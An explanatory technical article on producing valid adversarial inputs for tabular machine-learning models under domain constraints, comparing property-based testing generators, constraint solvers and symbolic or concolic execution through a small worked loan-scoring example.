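# Generating valid adversarial test inputs under domain constraints: constraint solving and gradient attacks

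## What makes a test input valid

In adversarial testing, a tester makes small changes to an input that a machine-learning model handles correctly, looking for a version that the model gets wrong. That version is called an adversarial input. Much of the early research concerned image recognition, where alterations too faint for a person to notice could change a model's answer. Researchers later studied models that use tabular data for credit scoring, fraud detection, medical diagnosis, and detecting hostile network traffic.

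Many combinations of values in a table row describe nothing real, a problem that images mostly lack. For example, a loan applicant can't have nine open accounts out of a total of eight. A credit model will still score such a row, and the score may be absurd, but no applicant will present it. A domain constraint is a rule that every real input obeys, such as "open accounts do not exceed total accounts", and a valid input satisfies all the stated domain constraints. A useful adversarial input has to be valid and still fool the model.

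Software testing and machine learning both have methods relevant to finding valid adversarial inputs. Software testers use methods such as property-based testing and symbolic execution, which treat validity as a requirement from the start. Machine-learning researchers often use gradient attacks, which change the input in whatever direction raises the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. They developed the best-known of these attacks on images, where validity was rarely a concern.

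The usual definition of an adversarial example still shows that origin. It does not require the example to describe anything real. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the definition in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies. A classifier f assigns a label to a vector x of d numbers, whose true label is y. An adversarial example is a vector x_adv for which ‖x_adv − x‖_p ≤ ε and f(x_adv) ≠ y. The bars denote the size of the change, and p selects the measure: p = 0 counts how many numbers changed, p = 2 gives the straight-line distance, and p = ∞ takes the largest single change. The constant ε, called the budget, is the largest change the test allows.

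### Why a pixel can change freely and a loan field cannot

The omission does little harm for images. Every pixel holds a number on the same scale, from 0 to 255, and a small shift in any of them leaves a picture that a person would describe in the same words. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) explains that the budget keeps the picture in the same class for a human viewer and also keeps it from turning into random noise. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying assumption in work on images that the attacker can alter features arbitrarily and independently of one another, and that all alterations are equally permissible.

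A field in a loan file has neighbours that depend on it. Much of the research on credit models uses the public loan records of Lending Club, an American online lender. In these records, as Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, the instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

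I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 and changes nothing else, the row describes an impossible loan, because the instalment should be $298.93. The row is invalid even if the change is tiny by any norm.

In network traffic, TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data, and only TCP uses the control markers known as flags, so a UDP record with TCP flags set is invalid. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that a system could detect and discard such records, so they pose no risk. Invalid inputs do, however, distort measurements of robustness. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans, warns that unconstrained changes easily produce unrealistic applicants and so confound claims about robustness. If a tester counts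 those applicants as successful attacks, the model looks weaker than it is against realistic applicants. If the tester instead discards them and few valid ones remain, the model looks safe because the attack was poor.

Ordinary software often checks for invalid inputs itself. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, use the example of a square-root function, which should raise an error when given a negative number. A valid input is one that meets the function's precondition, the condition required for a sensible result. A neural network has no such check and accepts any array of the right shape, so a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even when the picture shows a car.

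Generated images can also be invalid. In the same study, Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three image-classification tasks and judged the results with two automated validators and 220 human assessors. They counted an image as valid if a human could confidently give it a label from the task, a looser standard than realism. The automated validators classified 84% of the generated images as valid, but some valid images did not keep their original label. A person can judge an image's validity by looking at it, but Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, note that spotting a manipulated table row takes domain expertise, and that having experts check rows one at a time does not scale. Tabular data therefore needs explicit validity rules.

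### Four requirements

The simplest rules restrict the type or range of a single feature. For example, a count of accounts must be a whole number, an age must lie between 0 and 120, and a category must come from a fixed list. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an attack system for tabular models, gives the example of a phishing-page detector with a yes-or-no feature that records whether the page uses the "mailto" function. An attack that sets this feature to 0.5 produces a vector that matches no page. Testers can usually find such rules in the code that computes the features, but setting upper and lower limits takes more judgement. For the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues (2021) used the most extreme values in the training set as the limits. This is convenient, but a genuine applicant with a higher income than anyone in that set would count as invalid.

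Relations between features are harder, since each value in a row can be valid on its own while the row as a whole is impossible. The phishing vector from Ben-Tov and colleagues that has 0.5 for "mailto" also has this fault, because it says that 100% of the page's links are empty and that 20% of them lead to other sites. Some relations define one feature by a formula over others, such as total debt as the sum of mortgage debt and card debt, or body mass index from height and weight. Others are inequalities or implications. For example, a web address is at least as long as its hostname, and if it contains "http" it contains a slash. Simonetto and colleagues found 10 relations for the Lending Club loan data, 3 linear and 7 non-linear, and 360 for a dataset of botnet traffic. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reuses the same ten loan rules.

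Mutability specifies which features the attacker can change, and in which direction. A row with a different date of birth may be valid, but it belongs to somebody else. In the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 of the 47 input features as fixed because the lender controls them. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, includes the dataset partly because the borrower controls some fields and the institution controls others. In the botnet data, the attacker can increase the number of connections but not reduce it. The constraint language of the 2021 paper can express both kinds of restriction. Its formulas combine features and constants with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or", and they can also refer to a feature's original value. "This feature stays fixed" is an equation between the new value and the old one, and "this feature can only rise" is an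 inequality.

A vector can pass all these checks and still correspond to no object that anyone could make. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) analyse this requirement by distinguishing the problem space, which contains the real objects (programs, web pages, loan files), from the feature space, which contains the vectors that the model reads. Later papers have adopted this distinction. A feature mapping φ computes the vector x = φ(z) from the object z. Usually φ cannot be inverted. Several objects may share one vector, and some vectors correspond to no object.

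An attacker who works on real objects therefore faces different conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues list four: the attacker can use only the available transformations, the object must keep its meaning (altered malware must still do its damage), it must look plausible to a human inspector, and the changes must survive any automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these conditions can cause further changes to the feature vector. For example, an attacker may want to add a single feature to an Android app, a call to a system function. The call needs valid parameters, and those need more code, so other features change as well. These extra changes, which the paper calls side-effect features, are not chosen by following a gradient and may help the attack or ruin it.

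Two theorems in the paper connect the feature space to the space of real objects. If no vector that satisfies the feature-space constraints fools the model in the desired way, no real object does either. The converse requires the strong assumption that the attacker knows transformations that can produce every vector the constraints permit. Images come close to satisfying this assumption because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software generally does not. Loan files fall somewhere between, because an applicant can close an account but cannot change how the lender calculates its figures.

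### The common query

With the requirements separated, one question covers nearly all the methods. Given an input x with label y, find an x′ such that

- V(x′) holds,
- distance(x, x′) is within the budget, and
- f(x′) ≠ y.

V represents the stated domain constraints and, where mutability matters, also compares x′ with x. Ben-Tov and colleagues pose the problem almost exactly this way. Sheatsley and colleagues add a preference for the smallest change that works. The query accounts for whether anyone can build an object with the features of x′ only as far as the rules in V capture it. The quality of those rules depends on the expert who wrote them or the algorithm that learned them from data.

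The budget needs more care for tables than for images. Itzhakev and colleagues observe that straight-line distance and largest single change make sense only when all features are numbers on a common scale. A table may put income in dollars next to a count of accounts. As one remedy, Ben-Tov and colleagues give each numerical feature an allowance proportional to its range.

Even with a sensible scale, the correct label may change. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one feature but may rightly turn an approval into a rejection, in which case the model has made no mistake. The query relies on y remaining the correct label everywhere within the budget, which becomes less likely as the budget grows. Simonetto and colleagues note that an attack with a large enough budget always succeeds, because it can reach a legitimate member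 of the other class. They set the budget at 0.2 for the Lending Club data, where two scaled records can be at most 6.86 apart.

A generator, a program that turns random choices into test inputs, produces inputs that satisfy V, and the tester then runs the model on each. A solver takes the conditions as a logical formula and either returns values that satisfy it or reports that none exist, though it may also stop without an answer. A gradient attack starts at x and moves in the direction that raises the loss while staying within the budget, but its basic form does not check V. Any of these methods may return nothing, and this can happen for more than one reason.

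### A loan example

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences visible. Each record has three features: the number of open accounts o, the total number of accounts t, and the ratio r of open accounts to total accounts. The domain constraints are that o and t are integers, t ≥ 1, 0 ≤ o ≤ t, and r = o/t. The model computes

s = 5r + 0.1o − 0.1t − 3.5

and rejects the application when s is above 0. The original applicant has 8 open accounts out of 10, so r = 0.8 and s = 4 + 0.8 − 1 − 3.5 = 0.3. The model rejects the application, and the example takes rejection to be the correct answer, both for this record and for any valid record within the budget. That budget allows a change of at most 1 in o, 1 in t and 0.1 in r.

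Because o can be 7, 8 or 9 and t can be 9, 10 or 11, there are nine pairs to consider. Two of them drop out. With 7 open accounts out of 11 the ratio falls to 0.636, and with 9 out of 9 it rises to 1, both more than 0.1 away from 0.8. Seven valid records remain within reach, counting the original:

| o | t | r | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 0.778 | 0.19 | reject |
| 7 | 10 | 0.700 | −0.30 | approve |
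| 8 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.84 | reject |
| 8 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.30 | reject (original) |
| 8 | 11 | 0.727 | −0.16 | approve |
| 9 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.90 | reject |
| 9 | 11 | 0.818 | 0.39 | reject |

Exactly two records satisfy the query, (7, 10, 0.7) and (8, 11, 0.727). The relation r = o/t rules out most of the others. Without it, r could take any value from 0.7 to 0.9 regardless of the counts, and infinitely many records would fit the budget. These would include the record with the lowest score, (7, 11, 0.7), even though 7/11 is not 0.7.

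The example has no mutability rule, and adding one would shorten the list. If t counts every account the applicant has ever opened, it cannot fall, which rules out both records with t = 9. The record with 9 open accounts out of 10 is also ruled out, because a closed account would have to reopen. The two approved records remain. An applicant can reach (7, 10, 0.7) by closing an account, and (8, 11, 0.727) by opening a new account and closing an old one, so a real applicant could have either record. The Lending Club data has 47 features, too many to list the possibilities this way, so the tester has to search for valid inputs.

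## Property-based testing: generating inputs that satisfy a precondition

Property-based testing checks ordinary programs against general statements about their behaviour. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input of some kind, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. A tool then draws random inputs until one breaks the property or a set number of tests have passed. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for Haskell. Many other languages now have similar libraries, such as Hypothesis for Python.

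Many properties apply only to some inputs. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, write the general form as

∀x. Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x)

which reads "for all x, if Pre(x) then Post(x)". Pre is the precondition and Post is what should be true of any input that meets it. The usual example is a binary search tree, a data structure in which all values to the left of a node are smaller than the node's own value and all values to the right are larger. Inserting a number into a search tree should give another search tree. If the starting tree is out of order, the property holds trivially and the test has checked nothing about the insertion code.

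The search for adversarial inputs fits this form. Pre(x′) requires that V(x′) holds and that x′ lies within the budget, and Post(x′) requires that the model still gives the correct answer, f(x′) = y. An input that meets Pre and breaks Post is adversarial. The tester can run the model without knowing how it computes its score, but needs a supply of inputs that meet Pre. Most research on property-based testing with preconditions is about how to write the generator that supplies them.

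### Drawing and discarding

The easiest generator draws values of the right type and discards those that fail the precondition Pre. QuickCheck does this by default when a property contains an implication. *Beginner's Luck* (Lampropoulos, Gallois-Wong and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a school database in which every registered student should be taking at least one course. If student numbers are machine integers, a random number almost never belongs to a registered student, so QuickCheck discards nearly every test.

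If a share p of the draws satisfies Pre, the first usable input arrives on draw k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, so finding one takes 1/p draws on average. In the loan example, suppose the generator independently draws o from 7, 8 and 9, t from 9, 10 and 11, and r from the 21 values 0.70, 0.71, …, 0.90. That gives 3 × 3 × 21 = 189 equally likely records. Only three of them have r = o/t, namely (7, 10, 0.70), (8, 10, 0.80) and (9, 10, 0.90), so the tester needs 63 draws on average for each valid record. One of the three is adversarial, so finding it takes 189 draws on average.

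The generator never produces the other adversarial record, (8, 11, 0.727), because 8/11 is not on the grid. Drawing r from the whole interval would not help, because the chance of drawing exactly o/t would be zero. A tester could accept any r within 0.005 of o/t, which would allow all seven valid pairs to be generated at 27 draws each, but the check would then be looser than the rule.

Three features need only 63 draws, but two independent triples of this kind would need 63², or 3,969, and ten would need about 10^18. Yu and colleagues warn that the expected number of draws, 1/p, can grow exponentially with the size of the test case. A precondition may also be impossible to check reliably. Whether a C program has well-defined behaviour is undecidable, so no filter for compiler tests can always give the right answer.

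Discarding invalid inputs works well when valid ones are common enough. Yu and colleagues give the example of prime numbers. Roughly one in 700 numbers with 1,000 binary digits is prime, and that share falls only in inverse proportion to the number of digits. A generator that draws random numbers until one passes a fast primality test is therefore efficient on average.

### Building valid inputs by construction

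A constructive generator orders its choices so that the result is always valid. For the school database, it picks a student from the list of registered students. For the loans, it draws o and t and computes r. All nine pairs of o and t give valid records, and seven of them are within the budget, so a usable record takes on average 9/7, or about 1.3, draws instead of 63. Two of the nine records are adversarial, so finding the first one takes on average 4.5 draws instead of 189.

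The tester can remove the last two failures and make every draw usable by making the choices for t depend on o. If o is 7, the generator picks t from 9 and 10. If o is 8, it picks from 9, 10 and 11. If o is 9, it picks from 10 and 11.

The search-tree generator in *The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea recursively. It takes a lower and an upper limit. If no number lies within them, it returns an empty tree. Otherwise it chooses at random between an empty tree and a node. For a node, it picks a value x within the limits, then calls itself for the left branch with x − 1 as the new upper limit and for the right branch with x + 1 as the new lower limit. The resulting tree is always in order, so the generator never has to check it. Drawing labelled trees at random and keeping only the ordered ones would waste nearly all the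 work, because few trees with more than one or two nodes are in order.

Property-based testing and constraint solving both start from explicit conditions on the input, but much property-based testing, including every generator described so far, does not use a solver. The programmer reasons about the constraints in advance, when designing the generator.

That reasoning can take a lot of work. Lampropoulos and colleagues mention two research generators, one for pairs of machine states and one for well-typed programs, each more than 1,500 lines of Haskell. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what in a cloud service. According to the Cedar team, a working draft of the generator took about six months and 5,400 lines of code, and the developers have been adjusting it ever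 since. The programmer often also needs the precondition as a check, for instance to test that the tree is still in order after an insertion, and then has to keep the check and the generator consistent through every later change.

A generator is sound if everything it produces satisfies the precondition, and complete if it can produce everything that does. Incompleteness is harder to notice than unsoundness because it doesn't produce invalid inputs. *Covering All the Bases* (Zhou, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives a search-tree generator in which the line that lets it stop early is commented out. Every tree it returns is a correct search tree, but it can never return one that leaves out any number between the limits. With limits 0 and 10, for example, it can't produce the tree that contains only 1. To catch such gaps, the paper introduces coverage types, which describe the values that a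 generator is guaranteed to be able to produce, and a tool that checks OCaml generators against them. In the loan example, a generator that always sets t to 9 and picks o from 7 and 8 would be sound but would miss both adversarial records, however long it ran.

### Solving the precondition while generating

If the precondition already exists as code, a tool could derive inputs from it. One lightweight method is narrowing, in which the tool steps through the precondition and picks a value for each unknown when it reaches a constraint on that unknown. For example, to find a registered student, it goes through the list of registered students and decides at random at each name whether to stop there. If a value conflicts with a later constraint, the tool backtracks and tries another.

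How often that happens depends on the order in which the tool makes its choices. Take the condition 0 < x and x < 4 for a 32-bit integer. If the tool picks x after reading only 0 < x, it has about two billion candidates, of which only three also satisfy x < 4. In the loan example, a tool that fixed r on the grid first and then o would have 63 combinations, of which only three leave an allowed whole number for t. If it fixes o and t first, those values determine r.

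A constraint solver gathers all the conditions before it picks any values, which avoids backtracking, but storing and solving the conditions adds overhead. Lampropoulos and colleagues designed the language Luck to let the programmer choose between gathering conditions first and picking values early. The programmer writes the predicate once and marks the point at which Luck should pick a value for each unknown. If the mark comes after the whole condition 0 < x and x < 4, Luck has already narrowed x to 1, 2 and 3 before it picks. Weights on the branches control how often each kind of value appears, and the same code still works as an ordinary check. In their experiments, Luck needed about as many test cases per bug as hand-written generators, with much less testing code, but each test took 8 to 24 times as long as with compiled QuickCheck generators. Part of that gap arises because Luck is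 a prototype interpreter and uses its own simple constraint solver instead of an off-the-shelf one.

Some property-based testing tools call a standard solver for every input. *Type Targeted Testing* (Seidel, Vazou and Jhala, 2014) presents Target, a Haskell tool that uses an SMT solver, which can handle formulas that include arithmetic. Target's specifications are types with conditions attached, such as "an integer that is at least 0 and below r1". Target translates the conditions on a function's arguments into a formula, uses the solver to find a solution, turns the solution into inputs, runs the function on them, and checks the result. It then adds a condition that excludes that solution and runs the solver again.

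Target can test, for example, a function that rescales a score from the range 0 to r1 to the range 0 to r2, where each range excludes its upper end. The solver's first solution, with r1 = 1, r2 = 1 and a score of 0, passes the test. Target then excludes that solution, and the solver returns r1 = 1, r2 = 0 and a score of 0. The function returns 0, but the range 0 to r2 now contains no numbers, so Target reports a counterexample. Repeating the loop covers every valid input up to a chosen size, which random drawing cannot guarantee. However, each test requires a call to the solver, and the specification language is limited to conditions that the solver can handle.

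### Generators synthesised before testing

Programmers run tests often and want quick answers, so searching anew for each input can be too slow. Goldstein and colleagues therefore search once, before testing starts. Their tool, Palamedes, takes a predicate written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It returns a generator and a proof that the generator produces exactly the values that satisfy the predicate.

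Palamedes builds a generator by applying rules that match the form of the predicate. For "a equals 1", the rule gives a generator that always returns 1. An "or" becomes a random choice between two generators, and a pair of limits becomes a random draw between them. If a value depends on another value, as in "i equals j + 3, where j is 1 or 2", the generator draws j and computes i from it. The loan rule r = o/t has the same structure. Each rule leaves smaller predicates to solve, and the finished chain of rules provides both the generator and the proof that it is correct.

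Predicates on lists and trees are usually recursive, so they need one more step. Palamedes rewrites such a predicate as a fold, which reduces the structure to a single value, and then looks for the reverse, an unfold, which builds a structure from a starting value. For example, a check that a list has length k counts up by one for each element. The matching generator starts at k, counts down by one for each element it adds, and stops at zero.

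Some rules have side conditions. For example, drawing a value between two limits fails if the lower limit exceeds the upper. When Palamedes can't prove in advance that this won't happen, it inserts a check that may make the generator start again. It then tries to move the check ahead of the random choice, where a failed check only rules out that option. A generator without any of these restarts does no searching during testing.

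The evaluation used 32 predicates, some chosen to show particular features of Palamedes and others taken from earlier papers. On a laptop, with a limit of 900 seconds per predicate, Palamedes found generators for all but two. The times, averaged over 30 runs, ranged from about 40 milliseconds to 50 seconds, and 80% of the predicates took less than 3 seconds. All but three of the generators were free of restarts.

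Goldstein and colleagues compared it with Cobb, a tool that repairs incomplete generators and so needs a sketch of the answer. Cobb solved 13 of the 32 predicates when the sketch contained only the control flow, and 15 when just one element was missing. Another 20 person-hours of work added three more. Cobb took 12 minutes on search trees when given only the control flow. These results probably understate what Cobb can do, because nine of its failures were on very simple predicates for which it reported nothing to repair. Goldstein and colleagues suspect a bug in their own set-up or in Cobb's implementation.

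QuickChick, a tool for the proof assistant Rocq, produces generators almost instantly, but it requires predicates to be written as inductive relations. One of the 32 predicates could not easily be written that way, and ten required the user to merge conditions by hand. Palamedes is slower and less predictable but requires less work from the user. The experiment measured how quickly each tool finds a generator, not how many bugs the generators find. Goldstein and colleagues note that a synthesised generator may run more slowly than a hand-written one that uses the same algorithm.

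### Valid inputs that test very little

A sound and complete generator can still be poor for testing, because completeness only requires that every valid input has some chance of appearing. For the predicate "a is 1, 2, 3 or 4", Palamedes produces a chain of two-way choices that returns 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and 3 and 4 with probability 1/8 each. A common generator for natural numbers, which stops at each step with probability 1/2, returns n with probability 1/2^(n+1). Numbers above 30 appear about once in two billion draws, so testing is unlikely to find a bug that only such numbers trigger.

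Sampling uniformly from valid inputs can leave some cases almost untested. Lampropoulos and colleagues describe tests of a security system that use pairs of labelled 32-bit integers. To be valid, the two integers in a pair must be indistinguishable. Two integers labelled High always are, whatever their values, while two labelled Low must be equal. There are 2^32 valid High pairs for every valid Low pair, so uniform sampling would almost never test the Low case.

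The restart-free loan generator is slightly skewed too. It gives probability 1/6 to each of the four records with o = 7 or o = 9 and 1/9 to each of the three with o = 8. As a result, 27.8% of draws are adversarial, compared with 28.6% if all seven records were equally likely. That difference is trivial, but the same effect compounds over 47 features.

Ng and colleagues built Basalt, a library in which the tester can prove facts about a generator's distribution as well as its set of possible outputs. Basalt interprets the same code both as a program that draws random numbers and as a mathematical function that assigns a probability to each output. One example is a sound and complete generator for heaps, which are trees whose values never decrease on the way down. They prove that it returns the empty heap half the time, and that although it finishes with probability 1, the expected number of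 random choices per heap is infinite.

Ng and colleagues compared Basalt's speed with that of three established libraries, QuickCheck, OCaml's Base_quickcheck and Lean's Plausible. In each, they wrote generators with matching distributions for search trees, heaps, sorted lists and natural numbers. Over 20 trials, Basalt was faster than the other libraries on all four, and every difference was statistically significant. They also connected Basalt to Palamedes and to Specimen, a Lean version of QuickChick.

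Their larger tests used two real systems. For Cedar, they wrote the validity rules as 159 relations, from which Specimen derived about 54,500 lines of generator and supporting code in 57 seconds. The generators ran 2% to 3% slower than the same ones compiled for Plausible. The Cedar developers had repeatedly tuned their hand-written generator to control the size of its outputs, so Ng and colleagues proved matching limits for the derived one. For example, at least 27% of its schemas (the declarations Cedar checks a policy against) allow more than one kind of access request, provided the settings permit such schemas.

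The other system was Strata, an intermediate language for proving facts about programs, where they tested 157 properties and found 37 bugs. Some of the bugs were in the specifications and were found while proving the generators correct. One bug made the parser reject any generic function whose type variable began with the letter s. Trying to prove limits on program size also exposed a design fault. One parameter controlled both the depth of nesting and the length of each block, and the best limit they could prove on the expected number of loops grew factorially. After they split the parameter in two, the limit no longer depended on size. The 37 bugs show that the generators are useful, but the Strata study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of those bugs a generator with no proofs would have missed.

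### Shrinking a failing input

Randomly generated inputs that cause failures tend to be large and messy. Most property-based tools shrink them by trying simpler versions and keeping each one that still fails, but simpler versions of a valid input can easily be invalid.

In the loan example, suppose the tester has found (8, 11, 0.727), and "simpler" means closer to the original record, (8, 10, 0.8). A shrinker that edits one field at a time would try setting t back to 10, which gives (8, 10, 0.727). This record is closer to the original, and the model still approves it because s is about −0.06. But no applicant can have this record, because 8/10 is not 0.727.

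One remedy is to check the precondition again at every step, as QuickCheck does when the property contains an implication. This keeps the result valid, but the shrinker may waste many attempts. Hypothesis instead records the random choices behind the input, simplifies those, and runs the generator again, so every candidate is something the generator can produce. For the loans, the recorded choices would be the changes to o and t. Setting the change in t back to zero makes the generator recompute r as 0.8, and the model correctly rejects the result, so the shrinker keeps (8, 11, 0.727). If the generator is unsound, however, the shrunken input may be invalid.

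### Steering the generator towards failures

An ordinary generator is designed to produce valid inputs, regardless of how close they come to breaking the property. Random drawing is enough when two records out of seven are adversarial, but if only one valid record in a million fools the model, finding it takes about a million runs, even with a perfect generator.

Targeted property-based testing guides generation with a number that the tester wants to raise or lower. The tool favors variations on earlier inputs that improved that number. Hypothesis has an option for this. For the loans, the number can be the score s, which has to fall to 0 or below. Starting from the original record with s = 0.3, the tool might lower t by one, which raises s to 0.84, so it discards that change. Lowering o by one instead gives s = −0.30, which meets the target. The tool changes the generator's choices and the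 generator recomputes r, so the record is valid at every step. The method needs only the model's score, so it works for models that have no gradient.

Zest, a fuzzing tool for Java programs, also varies the random choices behind a generator. It keeps the choices whose inputs reach new parts of the program's code, and it separately considers inputs that the program accepts as valid. This suits programs with bugs in rarely executed branches. The loan model has only one branch that depends on the input, the comparison of s with 0, and any input that reaches the other side is already adversarial. A neural network likewise runs much the same instructions for every record. Code coverage therefore gives little guidance with such models, and the score is a better target.

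Even for ordinary software, guidance does not replace a good generator. Ng and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons. In one, coverage guidance only slightly increased the number of branches reached by generators that already built valid inputs. In the other, generators built for the precondition performed better overall than a weaker generator with coverage feedback. Ng and colleagues also warn that a small change early in the sequence of choices can alter everything the generator does afterwards, so the new input may have little in common with the old one.

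### What no generator can do efficiently

Yu and colleagues prove, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, that neither Palamedes nor any better tool can turn every precondition into an efficient generator. They call a generator efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of its output. The generator must be able to produce every valid input, but it can do so with any nonzero probabilities, so the negative results hold for generators with any distribution.

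If collision-resistant hash functions exist, some preconditions are easy to check but have no efficient generator. A hash function turns a long string of bits into a shorter one, so two different strings must sometimes give the same output, which is called a collision. You can check a claimed collision by computing both outputs and comparing them. But nobody knows a practical way to find a collision for a good hash function, and a fast generator would provide one, even if it produced only some of the collisions. Cryptographers have assumed for decades that collision-resistant hash functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

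Logical formulas that have solutions are easy to generate, even though deciding whether a given formula has one is a hard (NP-complete) problem. The generator picks the solution first, then builds the formula clause by clause so that the solution makes at least one part of each clause true. Testers call this planting a solution.

Yu and colleagues show, without relying on any unproved assumption, that all efficient generation has this structure. A set has an efficient generator exactly when there are fast ways to check membership using a certificate, to draw certificates, and to build a random member around a given certificate. In the loan example, the pair (o, t) is the certificate and r completes the record. The condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because the certificate may be the generator's own random bits, which a checker can verify by running the generator again. A programmer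 can use the theorem to know what to look for, but still has to find the certificate.

Their result on libraries is the most relevant to domain constraints. A tester with twenty rules would like to write a generator for each and let a library combine them. "Or" is easy because the library can choose between two generators at random. For "not", no general method exists unless two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are equal, which most researchers doubt. Formulas with solutions have an efficient generator, so a general "not" would give an efficient generator for formulas without solutions. The random choices that produced each such formula would then be a short proof that it has no solution, which would make NP and coNP equal.

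Inputs that satisfy two rules joined by "and" can be hard to generate even when each rule is easy to satisfy alone, again assuming that collision-resistant hash functions exist. Take records (x, y, u, v), where x and y are bit strings. One rule requires u to be the hash of x and v to be the hash of y, so a generator can draw x and y and compute the rest. Another rule requires x and y to differ and u and v to be equal, which is even easier to satisfy. A record that satisfies both rules contains a hash collision, which is hard to find by assumption.

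Palamedes handles many predicates that contain "and". This does not contradict the theorem, which rules out a general operation that takes any two efficient generators and returns an efficient one for the inputs they share. Palamedes examines the predicates themselves, and it sometimes fails. Yu and colleagues also identify a class of simpler predicates, those that a machine can decide with very little memory if it is allowed to guess, for which "and", "or" and "not" all preserve efficient generation. A library limited to these predicates is possible in principle. If the generator can call a perfect SAT solver, which solves formulas containing only true-or-false variables, it can handle every precondition in NP, but not harder ones.

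These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't determine how hard it is to generate records for one table with a fixed number of columns. Many domain constraints on tables are also easy to satisfy. If a rule defines one column by a formula over others, like the instalment on a loan, the generator can draw the other columns and compute that one. Generation gets harder when several rules restrict the same columns, as can happen among the 360 relations in the botnet data, or when the tester adds the condition that the model must be wrong. Checking that condition takes a single run of the model, but even a programmer who knows the domain constraints well may not know how to build a record that meets it.

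## Symbolic execution: solving for an input that reaches a chosen branch

Symbolic execution, studied since the 1970s, finds test inputs by solving conditions taken from a program's own code. It replaces the program's inputs with symbols that can stand for any value and records the condition for taking each branch. A constraint solver then looks for actual values that meet the recorded conditions. If a program checks its own inputs, its code already contains validity rules, so the tester doesn't have to design a generator around them.

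### From branches to a formula

Suppose a lender's program checks each loan record before processing it. The program also has a bug that makes it crash for any applicant with exactly three closed accounts:

```
1  if t < 1:       reject
2  if o < 0:       reject
3  if o > t:       reject
4  if r ≠ o/t:     reject
5  if t − o = 3:   crash
6  accept
```

Here o and t are integers. To reach the crash, a record has to get past lines 1 to 4 and then meet the condition on line 5. Joined together, these conditions are

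t ≥ 1 ∧ o ≥ 0 ∧ o ≤ t ∧ r = o/t ∧ t − o = 3

where ∧ means "and". This formula is a path condition. Every record that satisfies it takes this route through the program, and no other record does. An SMT solver might return (7, 10, 0.7), and running the program on that record confirms the crash.

A solver returns "sat" with a solution, "unsat" when none exists, and "unknown" when it stops without determining either. If line 5 tested for t − o = −1, the solver would return "unsat", because line 3 has already rejected every record with more open accounts than total accounts.

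Random testing can also find the bug on line 5. If t runs from 1 to 1,000 and o from 0 to t, there are 501,500 valid pairs, and 998 of them have t − o = 3. A generator that draws valid pairs uniformly finds the bug about once in 500 draws, which a computer can do almost instantly. A generator that draws t first and then o finds it about once in 177 draws, because it produces small totals more often. The solver is more useful when fewer inputs satisfy the condition. If the program crashed only for 212 open accounts out of 743, uniform drawing would take about half a million tests on average, but the formula would be no harder to solve.

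### Alternating between running and solving

A tool can also build path conditions from ordinary runs of the program. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes a tool for C programs that starts with a random input and records the branch conditions as the program runs. When the run ends, the tool negates the last condition whose other side it has not yet tried and solves the result together with the earlier conditions. It then runs the program on the solution and repeats the process. Researchers call this method concolic execution because each run is both concrete and symbolic.

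On the loan program, the search could go like this:

| Run | Input (o, t, r) | Run ends at | Conditions to solve next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (412, −90, 0.3) | line 1 | t ≥ 1 |
| 2 | (412, 1, 0.3) | line 3 | t ≥ 1, o ≥ 0, o ≤ t |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0.3) | line 4 | t ≥ 1, o ≥ 0, o ≤ t, r = o/t |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | line 6 | the same, and t − o = 3 |
| 5 | (0, 3, 0) | line 5, crash | |

The first input is nonsense, but each solution gets past at least one more check. Most applications have such filtering code, and Godefroid and colleagues point out that a purely random search typically gets stuck in it. One of their test programs was a small air-conditioning controller that fails only if it receives message 3 and then message 0. DART found the failure in 7 runs, whereas two random 32-bit messages have a 1 in 2^64 chance of being that pair.

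Running the program also helps with code that a solver can't handle. Godefroid (2012) describes a program that fails if x equals hash(y), where the hash function is too complicated to turn into a formula. A tool that only analyses the code cannot find values of x and y that trigger the failure. A concolic tool can run the program with some value of y, record what the hash function returns, and set x to that number.

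DART does the same with non-linear arithmetic, because its solver handles only linear constraints. This can produce an invalid record. Suppose the search starts from the valid record (8, 10, 0.8). DART replaces o/t with its value in that run, so the condition on line 4 becomes r = 0.8. When it then solves for t − o = 3, it might get (7, 10, 0.8), which the program rejects because 7/10 is 0.7. DART detects that the run has left the predicted path and restarts from a new random input. A solver that handles r = o/t directly would return a matching ratio.

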